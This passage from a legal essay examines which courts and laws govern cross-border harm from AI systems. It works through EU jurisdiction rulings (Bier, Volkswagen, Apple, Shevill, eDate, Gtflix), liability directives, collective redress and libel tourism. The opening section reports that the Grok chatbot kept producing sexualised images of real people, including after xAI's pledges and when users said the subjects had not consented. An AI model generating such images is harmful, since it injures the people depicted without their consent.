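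The changes were incomplete and did not last everywhere. Conger and colleagues found in late January that the restrictions did not cover Grok's app and website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October, citing Reuters, that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found such images still on the platform. Pressure works best while the public is watching. Once attention fades, it would take a binding decision to hold a company to its promises, and neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached one by their latest updates.

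Parallel inquiries are also wasteful. Ofcom, the ICO, the Commission and the Irish authority are all investigating the same feature on the same platform, and three of them opened cases against the same Dublin company. Each authority must collect its own evidence and hear the company's defence. Ofcom says it works closely with the ICO, which may reduce repetition within the UK.

Legal demands can also conflict. In January the Commission required X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, while British law requires platforms to take down illegal images swiftly and makes it an offence to possess sexual images of children. A company can usually satisfy both by storing the evidence securely under an agreement with the police, but someone has to arrange that in each country. The conflict would be harder to resolve if one country issued a worldwide order covering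 images that are lawful in another.

Small countries have the least influence over X. All six countries on TechSpot's list have at least 25 million people. If a country of half a million blocked Grok, X would lose few users, so the government would have little to bargain with. Ireland, with about five million people, is an exception because X chose to put its European company in Dublin. A victim in a small country outside the EU depends on authorities in California, London or Brussels getting X to make a change that applies to everyone.

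## Damage spread over many countries: the Rhine, Volkswagen and Apple's App Store

Regulators could fine the companies behind Grok or block the chatbot, but a woman who wants compensation for a fake image will usually have to sue. The court then has to decide where the harm happened. European courts have dealt with that question since a 1970s dispute over salt in the Rhine.

A French potash producer, Mines de Potasse d'Alsace, was discharging salty waste into the Rhine. Bier, a Dutch nursery downstream, watered its plants from the river and said the salt damaged them and forced it to take expensive countermeasures. Together with Reinwater, a foundation that works for cleaner water in the Rhine basin, it sued the French company in Rotterdam. The court declined to hear the case in 1975 because it thought only the French court for the place of the discharge could do so.

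The Brussels Convention, a 1968 treaty, determined where claimants could sue. They generally had to sue in the country where the defendant was based, but for torts, which are wrongs other than breaches of contract, they could also sue in "the place where the harmful event occurred". The word "occurred" was ambiguous because the discharge happened in France but damaged plants in the Netherlands. It is equally ambiguous in Article 73 of the AI Act.

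In *Bier v Mines de Potasse* (1976), the European Court of Justice held that the phrase covers both the place of the act and the place of damage, and that the claimant may choose between them. A tort claim links an act to some damage, so a court in either place may be close to useful evidence. If only the place of the act counted, the exception would often add nothing to the general rule, because companies tend to act where they are based, as Mines de Potasse did. Counting only the place of damage would deny claimants a court near the cause when the defendant had acted away from home. Most of the countries concerned already accepted both places in some form, so the ruling would not upset their law much.

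The ruling lets only the claimant choose the forum. Bier could compare the French and Dutch courts on language, cost and speed, and also on the law they would apply, because the two countries had no common rules at the time on which law governs a tort. This advantage is modest for a river, since salt flows only downstream and the polluter could easily foresee a Dutch lawsuit, but an online service can cause damage in all 27 EU countries.

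The Court has since tried to limit the number of places where claimants can sue. In *Marinari* (1995) it held that claimants cannot sue in a place just because they felt later consequences there of damage that first arose elsewhere. The rule on torts is now in Article 7(2) of the Brussels Ia Regulation of 2012 and covers defendants based in the EU.

### Where money is lost

Financial loss is harder to locate than physical damage such as dead plants. Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that falsified emissions data, and an Austrian consumer association, VKI, sued it in the Austrian city of Klagenfurt. According to Vallines in *VKI v VW and the diesel scandal*, the association was acting for 574 buyers. In its *Judgment in Case C-343/19 Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Volkswagen AG* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union placed the damage in the country where the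 buyers had bought their cars for more than they were worth.

The judges rejected Germany, where Volkswagen had installed the software, as the place of damage. Monckton Chambers' *EU Court rules that victims of Volkswagen emissions scandal can sue* explains that the cars were defective from the moment of installation, but the damage occurred only when someone bought one. The judges added that a manufacturer that tampers with cars sold in other countries can expect lawsuits there. The legal blog GAVC Law criticised this approach in *The CJEU's locus damni determination in Volkswagen* (2020), whose full title warns that it risks allowing suits almost anywhere.

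Even "the place of purchase" was unclear. *Remaining Questions About CJEU Judgment in VKI v Volkswagen* (2020), on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law, noted that the Austrian court had identified three places that could qualify. In 2024 the CJEU chose the place of delivery, in a case where the buyer had signed the contract in one country and received the vehicle in another.

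The Court was stricter in *VEB v BP* (2021). A Dutch shareholders' association sued the oil company BP in Amsterdam, alleging that it had misled investors about its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The losses appeared in Dutch investment accounts. The Court held that the location of the accounts was not enough to give Dutch courts jurisdiction when the misleading information was available worldwide. Investors could sue in the place of damage only if BP had a legal duty to publish information there because its shares were listed there, and BP had no such duty in the Netherlands.

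Suppose a Dutch saver loses €10,000 by following a chatbot's false financial advice. After *VEB*, having lost the money from a Dutch bank account probably wouldn't be enough to bring the case to a Dutch court. The saver would need another link to the Netherlands, such as a paid subscription that the company sells specifically to Dutch customers.

### Apple's Dutch store as a place

Apple keeps 15% or 30% of the price of apps that outside developers sell in its App Store. Two Dutch foundations say the commission is excessive and that users pay for it through higher prices. They sued in Amsterdam on behalf of everyone who had bought apps in the Dutch version of the store.

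Apple argued that no harmful event had occurred in the Netherlands and that, even if one had, the Amsterdam court could hear only claims about purchases made in Amsterdam. It also argued that the special rule for torts did not apply at all if nobody could locate each user's loss. The foundations would then have had to sue Apple's European distributor in Ireland under the general rule.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2025) went against Apple. The Court treated the Dutch App Store as a "virtual space" that corresponds to the whole of the Netherlands because the store is in Dutch, serves users whose Apple accounts are linked to the Netherlands, and offers some apps made for that market. A Dutch user who buys an app from the store while in Spain therefore suffers the loss in the Netherlands.

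The Court also declined to use the test it had set for victims of a price-fixing cartel, which looks at where each buyer bought the goods or has its registered office. Applying that test to millions of unnamed app users could have divided the claim among 11 Dutch district courts. Any Dutch court with the power to hear this kind of collective action may now hear the whole claim. The Dutch court still has to decide whether Apple charged too much.

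Hess (2025), in *The CJEU Acting as a Lawmaker*, called the judgment a fundamental expansion of a rule meant to be an exception. The official report on the 1968 treaty gives his argument some support. In its example, a claim over an accident in The Hague can be brought before a court in The Hague but not before other Dutch courts. Gilles Cuniberti replied in EAPIL's *A Different Reading of Apple Nederland Store* (2025) that the international part of the case was easy, because Apple had aimed the store at a single country. He added that EU legislators could reverse the Court. Hess and Cuniberti can both be right, since Hess's complaint is mostly about which court within the Netherlands may act.

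Cuniberti also noted that the case would have been much harder if the store had not focused on one country. Most chatbots do not focus on one country.

### Where an AI system does its damage

In *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU*, Curzio Fossati, a researcher at the University of Cagliari, applies these rulings to AI. Fossati starts from a 2014 decision that the place of the act, for a defective product, is where it was manufactured. An AI system may have several such places: where engineers developed the algorithm, where a company turned it into software, and where someone installed the software in a device. If they are all in California, no European court has jurisdiction based on the place of the act, and the claimant loses one of the two options that Bier had.

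The place of damage can also be hard to determine. In an earlier case about a defective product, the Court looked for the place where normal use of the product first caused harm. That test works for a self-driving car that hits a wall, but less well for software that someone used online from an unknown location. The place of purchase doesn't help with a free chatbot. Fossati cites a proposal by the Italian scholar Benedetta Cappiello to use the place where the user downloaded the software, but this could be an airport the user was only passing through.

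The *Apple* approach ignores where the user was at the time, so it would not matter if they were at an airport. To use it, a court would have to identify a national market within a worldwide service. Language counted in *Apple*, but it is weak evidence when one model answers in dozens of languages. Local prices, local payment methods and country-specific terms would be better evidence. With these, a court could assign paying subscribers to a national market more easily than free users, although free users may suffer the same harm.

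The rulings also apply only to defendants based in the EU. In the *Apple* case, the Amsterdam court had to use Dutch national rules to decide whether it could hear the claim against the American parent company. An AI developer with no European subsidiary would face the national rules of each country where someone sued it. The European Commission's *Review of EU rules on jurisdiction and the recognition and enforcement* (2026) lists common rules for non-EU defendants among the options for reform, but the Commission doesn't plan a proposal until late 2027.

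### One defect, many laws

Once a court has accepted a case, it has to decide which country's law to apply. The Rome II Regulation departs from *Bier* here, because its general rule, Article 4, starts from the place of damage and disregards the place of the act. A claimant who can choose between a French and a Dutch court should therefore get the same law in both. This removes much of the reason to prefer one EU court over another, though costs, speed and procedure still differ.

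As with jurisdiction, only direct damage counts. When someone dies in a road accident abroad, relatives at home claim under the law of the country where the accident happened. If someone died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, relatives in another country would presumably also have to claim under the law of the country where the person died.

Article 7 has a different rule for environmental damage. Victims may choose the law of the country where the polluter acted instead of the law of the country where they suffered. Bier's nursery would now have a choice of law as well as a choice of court, and a polluter in a country with strict rules could not avoid them by sending its waste downstream to a country with lax ones. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports proposals to give the same choice to victims of companies' human rights abuses abroad. A similar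 rule for AI, which Rome II does not contain, would let a victim in a country with weak liability law rely on the law of the country where the provider built the model.

Article 5, the sequence of rules for products described earlier, usually leads to the victim's home law if the company marketed the product there. Courts apply it to each victim separately, so claims over a single defect can fall under as many laws as there are countries with victims. Suppose an Irish company designs and builds an e-bike in Ireland and sells it in the EU and Morocco, and the bike's AI braking software sometimes fails. The table leaves out claims based on the sales contract.

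| Injured rider | EU courts open to the rider | Law that governs |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Germany, and bought the bike and crashed there | Ireland or Germany | German law in either court |
| Lives in Spain, bought the bike there and crashed in Portugal | Ireland or Portugal | Spanish law in either court |
| Lives in Belgium, but bought the bike and crashed in France | Ireland or France | Belgian law in Ireland, probably French law in France |
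| Lives in Morocco, and bought the bike and crashed there | Ireland | Moroccan law |

The Belgian rider's choice of court changes which law applies because France and six other EU countries follow a 1973 Hague convention on product liability instead of Rome II. The convention gives more weight to the place where both the accident and the purchase happened. Henckel (2023), in *Issues of conflicting laws*, doubts whether the convention's drafters had anything like software in mind, but thinks including AI would be in its spirit. If the convention does cover AI, forum shopping remains possible in product liability, the area of law that matters most for faulty AI.

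Article 5 fits the e-bike better than the chatbot. Rome II does not define "marketed", but scholars generally think that offering a product to the public counts as marketing it, even without advertising. Fossati concludes that a company whose software anyone can download has marketed it everywhere, and could hardly claim not to have foreseen a victim in a particular country. He thinks this is good for victims, because their home law would nearly always apply, but that it may discourage companies from offering AI online.

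Copyright law is national, and material copied onto a website may infringe it in any country where people can open the page. According to the Commission's staff document, a court may have to apply all those laws in one case. Some experts propose applying only the law of the country with the closest connection.

In competition cases, if a company's conduct distorts markets in several countries, a claimant who sues in the company's home court may base the whole claim on that court's law, provided that the local market is among those directly and substantially affected. Rome II has no equivalent rule for product liability.

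### Two attempts at an AI rule

The European Parliament tried to create a special rule in October 2020, when it sent the Commission a draft regulation on liability for AI. For harm on EU territory, the draft would have made operators of high-risk systems liable without fault, and operators of other systems liable if they were at fault. For systems that were not high-risk, the law of the member state where the harm occurred would have set the amount of compensation and the time limit for suing.

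Jan von Hein, a German specialist in private international law, objected in *Forward to the Past* (2020) that the draft followed the place of harm rigidly. It had no exception for a victim and an operator who live in the same country, no escape clause for cases more closely linked to another country, and no freedom for the parties to agree on which law applies. It also dropped Rome II's preference for an injured consumer's home law, which made it more favourable to operators than the existing rules. He compared the draft to American doctrine of the 1930s and called it a "regrettable step backwards".

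His criticism is convincing for a consumer who travels. A German tourist injured by a faulty AI system in Greece would have had to claim under the draft as it applied in Greece, and could not have relied on German law. But his criticism leaves out an advantage of the draft. For high-risk systems, it set its own rules on liability, compensation and time limits for the whole EU, so it would have mattered less which country's law applied. Victims outside the EU would not have benefited, since the draft would not have covered a German operator whose system injured someone in Switzerland.

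In September 2022 the Commission proposed a narrower measure, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let judges order providers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases it would also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The proposal contained no rule on which country's law applies, so Rome II would have decided that. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault claims over AI therefore still depend on national law. The job applicant in the earlier example, whom biased software rejected because of her sex, would have to find out which country's discrimination law protected her and prove her case under it.

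### The new Product Liability Directive

The part that survived, the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive under which scholars disagreed over whether software without a physical carrier was a product. The new text includes software and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but they do not have to prove fault.

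Two presumptions make proof easier for the victim. A court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule, such as one in the AI Act, meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. It may also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the victim shows that they are likely but the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove. The second presumption matters for AI because users cannot examine a model's training.

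The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so neither the rejected applicant nor the saver who followed bad advice could claim under it.

The directive will narrow the differences in the e-bike table, because German, Spanish, Belgian and French law will contain much the same liability rules, although judges will still award different amounts. The Moroccan rider does not benefit. Unlike the AI Act, the directive has no territorial rule of its own, and it covers a victim only if Rome II or the Hague convention leads to the law of a member state. The Irish company could therefore owe a Moroccan less than a German for the same faulty brakes.

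Poesen, in *Jigsaw Pieces Falling into Place*, finds that the AI Act and the directive mostly fit together for people who live in Europe. In his example, a company from outside the EU sells hospitals in one member state a system that gives patients medicine. If the system harms a local patient, that state's law and the directive apply. A member state's law would also apply if the patient had come from another member state for treatment. He is probably right about products sold openly in Europe. The AI Act and the directive fit together less well when a provider outside the EU sells only to customers outside the EU and one of them uses the results in Europe. The AI Act can cover this, but the provider may never have marketed anything in an EU country.

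Cappiello (2026), in *Converging substantive and choice-of-law rules in AI-related harm*, argues that the EU has regulated AI's safety and liability but largely neglected applicable law and jurisdiction, which risks uneven enforcement. She wants legislators to address both sets of rules together or, failing that, to revisit the existing rules on applicable law. Pinheiro (2026), in *Law Applicable to International AI Torts, A Note on a Forthcoming Contribution*, notes that EU instruments already address most of these issues and that national law fills the gaps. His full proposals are due in May 2027.

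Fossati's plan, the most concrete, would let the victim's home country determine both the court and the law, unless the provider proved that it did not intend to market the system there. Courts could judge that intention from the language, currency and web address of the provider's site. Using a single place would end the choice that began with *Bier*, but victims in 50 countries would still sue in 50 countries under 50 laws. The Commission said in January 2025 that it might be too early for special AI rules in Rome II.

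### Pooling small claims

When harm is spread thinly over many people, the choice of court matters little if nobody finds it worth suing. Apple's commission on a €5 app is at most €1.50, and only part of that could be excessive, so it makes no sense for a single buyer to hire a lawyer over it. A foundation that sues on behalf of all buyers can spread the cost of the economic evidence over millions of purchases, and the court has to examine that evidence only once.

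The *Apple* ruling makes such claims practical because the foundations did not have to name or locate a single user at the start. Under Dutch law the result binds everyone in the group who is established in the Netherlands and does not opt out. The court must still find that the members' claims raise sufficiently common questions and that the group is large enough. If most of the group is outside the Netherlands, the case needs some other close link to the country. These rules and the relative ease of funding have made the Netherlands a popular place for organisations, rather than individuals, to forum shop by bringing collective claims. Hess accuses the Court of favouring the Dutch model over those of other member states.

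A 2020 EU directive requires every member state to let qualified organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, and it now covers breaches of the AI Act. *From collective harm to redress*, published by the European consumer organisation BEUC in September 2026, reported that Spain was the only member state that had not finished adopting the directive. The Spanish parliament had postponed its deadline for amendments 53 times.

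A claim for victims in several countries is much harder. An organisation can sue at the company's seat, which for many technology firms is Ireland, but Irish law largely forbids outsiders from funding lawsuits for profit. The Irish court would also have to apply the law of each victim's country. In *Upgrading EU Private International Law for effective collective redress* (2025), BEUC calls the current rules a barrier to cross-border actions and asks for a rule that identifies the competent court. The most ambitious option in the Commission's review includes special rules for collective claims. The review's public consultation closed on 24 November 2026, according to Conflict of Laws' *Public consultation on jurisdiction rules and recognition and enforcement of judgments* (2026).

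Pooling claims also suits some harms better than others. App buyers all suffered the same kind of loss, which a court can calculate from sales records. People who became ill after long conversations with a chatbot have different histories. A collective claim could settle whether the chatbot was defective, but each person might still have to show that the defect caused the illness. The new directive's presumptions would help if the court accepted that causation was likely but excessively difficult to prove.

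Finally, an organisation can only sue over harm it knows about, and a national claim covers only that country's victims. In the earlier example, a fault seriously injures one user in a million each year. If everyone in the Netherlands and Malta used the chatbot, a Dutch foundation could find about 18 victims a year, enough to suspect a common cause if they came forward. Malta, with around half a million people, would have about one victim every two years, so an organisation there would have no group to represent.

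## Online defamation and the choice of court

Defamation harms a person's reputation through a false statement, and the harm occurs wherever someone reads the statement and knows whom it is about. Since the *Bier* ruling on salt pollution in the Rhine, claimants in Europe have been able to sue where the damage occurs, so a publisher could in principle face lawsuits over a single web page in every country where someone reads it. The Rome II Regulation's common EU rules on which country's law applies do not cover defamation, so a claimant who chooses the court may also be choosing the law.

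### Five copies in Yorkshire

In September 1989 the newspaper France-Soir reported on a police drug operation at a currency exchange in Paris. The article named the company, Chequepoint, and "a young woman by the name of Fiona Shevill-Avril". Fiona Shevill, who lived in North Yorkshire, had worked for the company for three months that summer. She and three Chequepoint companies sued the newspaper's publisher for libel in London, claiming that the article accused them of laundering drug money. France-Soir printed an apology in November but denied that English courts could hear the case.

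In *Shevill v Presse Alliance* (1995), the European Court of Justice ruled that libel victims can sue in the country where the publisher is established for all the harm they suffered. They can also sue in any country where the newspaper circulated and they say their reputation suffered, but only for the harm in that country. Lawyers call this second option the mosaic principle, because each court deals with one piece of the damage. The Court reasoned that local judges are best placed to assess a libel in their own territory.

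The circulation figures show how small one share of the harm can be. Suppose a court valued the whole harm at €100,000 and divided it by the number of copies.

| Place | Copies | Share of the damages |
|---|---|---|
| France | 237,000 | €93,861 |
| Other European countries, without England and Wales | 15,270 | €6,048 |
| England and Wales | 230 | €91 |

Judges do not have to divide damages this way, and for Shevill the result would be misleading. She had spent one summer in Paris, so few French readers can have known her. Only five copies reached Yorkshire, but one read by a neighbour could have hurt her more than thousands read in Lyon. The French Chequepoint company was in the opposite position, because it was not alleged to do any business in England.

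Shevill did not have to prove that any reader thought worse of her, because English law at the time presumed damage in libel cases. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, let the claim go ahead in 1996. According to the case summary *Shevill and Others v Presse Alliance SA*, Lord Jauncey reasoned that even nominal damages recognise that a claimant has suffered some harm.

Philippe Léger, who advised the European judges on the case as advocate general, thought the mosaic removed any risk of forum shopping. A claimant who sues in a country with generous damages can recover them only for the copies sold there. Treppoz (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, adds that the limit was aimed especially at claimants seeking to sue in British courts.

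### The centre of interests

Web pages have no print run, a problem the Court dealt with in 2011 when it decided two cases together. In one, a man released on parole in Germany wanted an Austrian website, eDate Advertising, to stop using his full name in reports about his crime. In the other, the French actor Olivier Martinez sued in Paris over an English-language story on a British newspaper's website claiming he was back with the singer Kylie Minogue.

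The Court gave victims a new option to sue for all the damage in the country where they have their centre of interests. The judges thought that a court there could best assess how online material affects a person's reputation. Under the definition quoted in Conflict of Laws' *ECJ Rules in E-Date Advertising and Martinez* (2011), the centre of interests is usually the country of habitual residence, but it can be another country with which the person has a particularly close link, for example through work.

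The Court also kept the mosaic approach and adapted it to the web. A claimant may sue in each member state where the content "is or has been accessible", but only for the damage caused there. *Shevill* had required that the publication be distributed in that state and that the claimant allege injury to reputation there.

Treppoz calls the new forum a small revolution, since claimants normally have to sue in the defendant's country and the Court had earlier refused to let an investor sue at home merely because the loss was felt there. He explains the change as a policy of compensating victims for the particular dangers of the internet. He reads the power of the victim's home court as worldwide. Gerard Hogan, an Irish judge who served as an advocate general, described it more narrowly, as covering damage throughout the Union.

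A court in a person's home country may still apply foreign law. Under Italian rules, the law of a person's nationality determines whether they have a right to their image at all. Treppoz gives the example of Khaby Lame, an influencer born in Senegal who lives in Italy. If Lame did not have Italian nationality and sued in Italy over a fake video of himself, the judge would look to Senegalese law to decide whether he had that right. French courts apply the law of the place of the wrong, which a draft French code would define as the victim's centre of interests. The actress Catherine Deneuve could then bring one lawsuit in France, under French law alone, over a fake made in the United States and shown worldwide.

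### Removal orders and people nobody named

Victims of online lies often want the text removed more than they want money. In 2017 the Court ruled on a case brought by Bolagsupplysningen, an Estonian company that did most of its business in Sweden. A Swedish trade association had put the company on an online blacklist, saying it "deals in lies and deceit", and many hostile comments followed. The company sued in Estonia for damages, a correction and removal of the comments.

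The Court held that companies also have a centre of interests, in the country where they carry out the main part of their activities, so a company registered in one country may sue in another. The ruling probably didn't help Bolagsupplysningen, whose staff were in Estonia but whose customers and lost sales were in Sweden.

The Court also held that a person cannot ask a country's courts to order a page's removal or correction merely because the page is accessible there. IPPT's *CJEU on jurisdiction regarding online publications* explains that online content is in principle available everywhere, so a request to remove it is "single and indivisible" and only a court with power over all the damage can grant it. Hogan (2021), in *Conclusions de l'avocat général*, adds that a website can pay damages in one country and nothing in another, but it cannot obey both a court that orders a correction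 and one that forbids it.

Marongiu Buonaiuti (2022), in *Jurisdiction Concerning Actions by a Legal Person for Disparaging Statements*, finds this too simple, because location blocking can hide a page in a single country. Hogan himself noted that, for this reason, a request to block access might be divisible, unlike a request to delete. Marongiu Buonaiuti concedes that EU policy discourages such barriers between member states.

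A claimant can sue at their centre of interests only if the text identifies them. In 2021 the Court decided a case against Mittelbayerischer Verlag, a regional newspaper publisher in Bavaria. For a few hours, its website had called Treblinka a Polish extermination camp, when in fact it was a German camp in occupied Poland. A Polish survivor of Auschwitz sued in Warsaw, although the article did not mention him. According to Conflict of Laws, the Polish court had asked about factors including the language of the website, its intended readers and the claimant's wartime experiences. The Court adopted a narrower test, under which the text must contain objective and verifiable elements that identify the claimant, directly or indirectly, as an individual. Without that requirement, any offended member of a nation of 38 million could sue a local German newspaper.

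### Why the Court kept the mosaic

The Court could have abolished the mosaic rule for online content in *Gtflix Tv*, also decided in 2021. Gtflix, a Czech producer of adult films, accused a Hungarian competitor of disparaging it on several websites. It sued in Lyon, where neither was based. It first asked for removal, a correction and a symbolic €2, and on appeal raised its damages claim to €10,000.

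Michal Bobek, another advocate general, had already urged the Court in the Estonian case to give up the mosaic. Bizer's *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek on jurisdiction* summarises Bobek's objection that online posts have no copies to count. Machine translation makes it harder still to say how much harm a Swedish text does in Portugal. Publishers cannot predict which of 28 countries (the number before the UK left) they will be sued in. Bobek also argued that the extra courts do little for genuine victims, who can already claim all their damages at home, and mostly help people who want to wear an opponent down with lawsuits.

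Marongiu Buonaiuti finds it inconsistent that the Court treats online content as indivisible when somebody asks for its removal, but assumes that the damage from the same content divides neatly by country. He suspects that Gtflix chose France for its fast summary procedure and its daily fines on defendants who disobey a court order. These helped Gtflix little, because the French courts could not order removal and only a modest claim for money remained in Lyon.

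The Court nevertheless kept the mosaic rule for damages. *Dissemination of allegedly disparaging remarks on the internet* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021) gives its reasons. A claim for money can be partial, unlike a claim for removal. A local court is "perfectly capable" of assessing local damage on local evidence. The regulation also contains no further condition, so judges should not add one that might shut claimants out of a court where they say they suffered harm.

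Buzzoni (2022), in *CJEU Adds a New Piece to the 'Mosaic' in Gtflix Tv*, finds the ruling unpersuasive because the Court left out its own principle that exceptions to the rule of suing defendants in their home courts should be read narrowly. Buzzoni adds that the ruling fits poorly with two others from 2021, on an Auschwitz survivor and on BP's shareholders, in which predictability for the defendant decided the outcome.

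Hogan's opinion contains a better defence of the mosaic than the judgment does. Because defamation law differs between countries and each court in the mosaic applies its own country's law to its own country's damage, the judgments cannot truly contradict one another. Lawsuits are expensive, so few people will file in many countries. Those who can afford to harass a critic could do so without the mosaic, because each subsidiary of a corporate group has its own centre of interests and can sue there. Publishers can also ask a court with full jurisdiction to declare, before they are sued, that they did nothing wrong.

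Hogan also suggested that defendants ask courts to pause or combine related cases. However, Marongiu Buonaiuti shows that a court can pause its case but cannot transfer it to the other court in the mosaic, because that court has no jurisdiction over damage outside its own territory.

Hogan wanted to keep the mosaic but limit it to countries at which the content was directed. Under that test, French courts could have heard the case if Gtflix had an appreciable number of customers in France who were likely to see and understand the comments. The Court rejected his proposal. It seems the best option, because it would have preserved Shevill's claim in England while ruling out lawsuits in countries where nobody had heard of the claimant. The Institute of International Law, an association of scholars, went further in 2019 with a model law under which a victim brings one action for all the harm.

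### Where the text is read, or where the edition began

Australia's highest court took up the question in 2002, nine years before the Europeans did. Dow Jones, an American publisher, had put an article from its magazine Barron's on a subscription website, and the Melbourne businessman Joseph Gutnick sued over it in his home state of Victoria. Dow Jones argued that it had published the article in New Jersey, where it kept its servers. Of the site's 550,000 subscribers, about 1,700 had paid with Australian credit cards.

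In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* the judges held that a defamatory text does its harm when a reader gets it in a form they can understand, which on the web happens where the reader downloads it. A rule based on the server's location would have let publishers choose their law by choosing a data centre. The judges also thought publishers could predict where they might be sued, since they know a website is open to everyone. Hogan relies on that passage to defend the mosaic.

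The ruling is narrower than it sounds. The claimant must have a reputation in the place where people read the text, and a publisher who knows whom an article is about usually knows where that person lives. Gutnick claimed only for damage in Victoria and promised not to sue elsewhere, so his case resembled a single local claim under the European mosaic approach.

Most American states instead follow the single publication rule, which treats one edition of a book or newspaper as one publication. The victim brings one lawsuit covering the harm in every state. The rule protects publishers from separate lawsuits in fifty states and from a new filing deadline with every copy sold, but it makes the location of that one lawsuit more important.

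In *Keeton v Hustler* (1984), Kathy Keeton, who lived in New York, sued an Ohio magazine company in New Hampshire. She had hardly any connection with the state, but it was the only one where the deadline for suing had not passed. Hustler sold 10,000 to 15,000 copies there each month, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough for New Hampshire to hear a claim for nationwide damage. If Europe had followed this approach in 1995 instead of the mosaic principle, an English court could have awarded damages for all 252,500 copies of France-Soir, although only 230 were sold in England.

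On the same day, in *Calder v Jones*, the Supreme Court let the actress Shirley Jones sue a reporter and an editor from Florida in her home state of California. California was the "focal point" of the story because it described her life there, relied on Californian sources and harmed her there. Later courts have read the decision narrowly. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to let a Virginia prison warden sue two Connecticut newspapers in Virginia over web articles, because the newspapers had written for Connecticut readers. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the victim cannot be the only link between a defendant and a state. American courts therefore look at the place the writer was targeting, while European courts look mainly at where the victim lives.

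### London and the libel tourists

Libel tourism is a form of forum shopping in which someone sues for defamation in a country with little connection to the dispute because its law favours claimants. Most complaints about it concerned London. English law presumed damage, made the defendant prove that the statement was true, and left the loser with very large legal bills. In *Berezovsky v Forbes* (2000), the House of Lords let two men who lived in Russia sue an American magazine that had sold roughly 1,900 copies in England and Wales, against more than 780,000 in North America. But both men had real connections with England, so even this well-known case is a doubtful example of libel tourism.

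*Funding Evil*, a 2003 book by the American writer Rachel Ehrenfeld, accused the Saudi businessman Khalid bin Mahfouz of financing terrorism, which he denied. Her publisher did not sell the book in Britain, but buyers there ordered 23 copies online. Bin Mahfouz sued in London. Ehrenfeld refused to take part, and in 2005 a judge awarded him and two of his sons £10,000 each, plus costs. Bin Mahfouz never tried to collect the money in the United States, and in 2007 New York's highest court held that it could not hear her own lawsuit against him.

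English judges could already stop the weakest cases. In 2005 the Court of Appeal threw out a claim by another Saudi businessman, Yousef Jameel, against Dow Jones. Only five people in England had opened the online document he complained about, three of them from his own side. The judges thought the cost of a trial would be out of all proportion to what he could gain.

Research for a Ministry of Justice working group on High Court cases in 2009 did not find a significant number with foreign litigants. Campaigners replied that the harm came from threats that never reached a court. Their best evidence is *Alms for Jihad*, a book by two American authors that Cambridge University Press agreed to pulp in 2007 after bin Mahfouz threatened to sue. Neither court statistics nor campaigners can show how many other books or articles were withdrawn this way. The problem was probably larger than the official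 count but smaller than the headlines suggested.

### Three laws against libel tourism

The US Congress responded to Ehrenfeld's case with the SPEECH Act of 2010, which bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. The act works well for an author whose money is all in the United States, but it does not stop the foreign trial or protect a publisher's assets abroad.

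The American SPEECH Act also applies when people sue where they do business. The owners of Trout Point Lodge, a hotel in Nova Scotia, won more than C$400,000 in a Canadian court from a blogger in Mississippi who had attacked them. Under the act, an American appeals court refused in 2013 to enforce the judgment, partly because the blogger had not defended the Canadian case and nobody had tested whether his statements were false.

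Section 9 of the Defamation Act 2013 changed English law so that a court may hear a claim against a defendant from outside the UK only if England and Wales is "clearly the most appropriate place" to sue, out of all the places where the statement appeared. The section originally exempted defendants from the EU, whom the *Shevill* rules covered, but it has applied to them since Brexit. The act's explanatory notes suggest that if a statement was published 100,000 times in Australia and 5,000 times in England, Australia would be the more appropriate place to sue. France-Soir's ratio of French to English copies was about 1,000 to one, so the companies that sued alongside Shevill would almost certainly fail today. Shevill herself could argue that England was the only place where readers knew her, but she would also have to prove serious harm under another section.

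Courts have also applied section 9 against people who live in England. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist living there, sued the Bitcoin investor Roger Ver, who had called him a fraud for claiming to have invented the currency. In 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld a refusal to hear the case because most readers were outside England and the United States had the largest share. The refusal did little injustice, as the High Court found in 2024 that Wright had not invented Bitcoin. But an honest person with an international following could also be refused a hearing in their home court.

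The section does not protect defendants based in Britain. In 2021 the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich was able to sue the journalist Catherine Belton and her publisher HarperCollins in London over her book *Putin's People* because both were based in Britain. The parties settled that year.

The EU's 2024 directive on abusive lawsuits covers cross-border civil cases against people who speak out on public matters. Supporters named it after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who faced more than 40 libel suits when she was murdered in 2017. Courts can dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, demand security for costs and make the claimant pay the defendant's costs. Member states must refuse to enforce judgments from abusive lawsuits outside the EU, and victims of those lawsuits can claim compensation in their home courts.

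The directive reduces the harassment that worried Bobek and adds the tougher costs rules that Hogan wanted. But it leaves the mosaic in place, so a claimant with a weak but not hopeless case can still sue in any of 27 countries. The deadline for adopting the directive passed only in May 2026, too recently for there to be many rulings.

Excessive awards within the EU are a separate problem. Petersen Weiner's *„El clásico“ of Recognition and Enforcement* discusses Real Madrid's Spanish damages award against the French newspaper Le Monde. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised that a country may refuse to enforce damages so high that they breach freedom of expression, and the EU Court of Justice broadly agreed in October 2024.

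### A new text for every reader

All these tests assume a text written once and available to many readers. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers, and a false claim may not exist anywhere until somebody asks about the victim.

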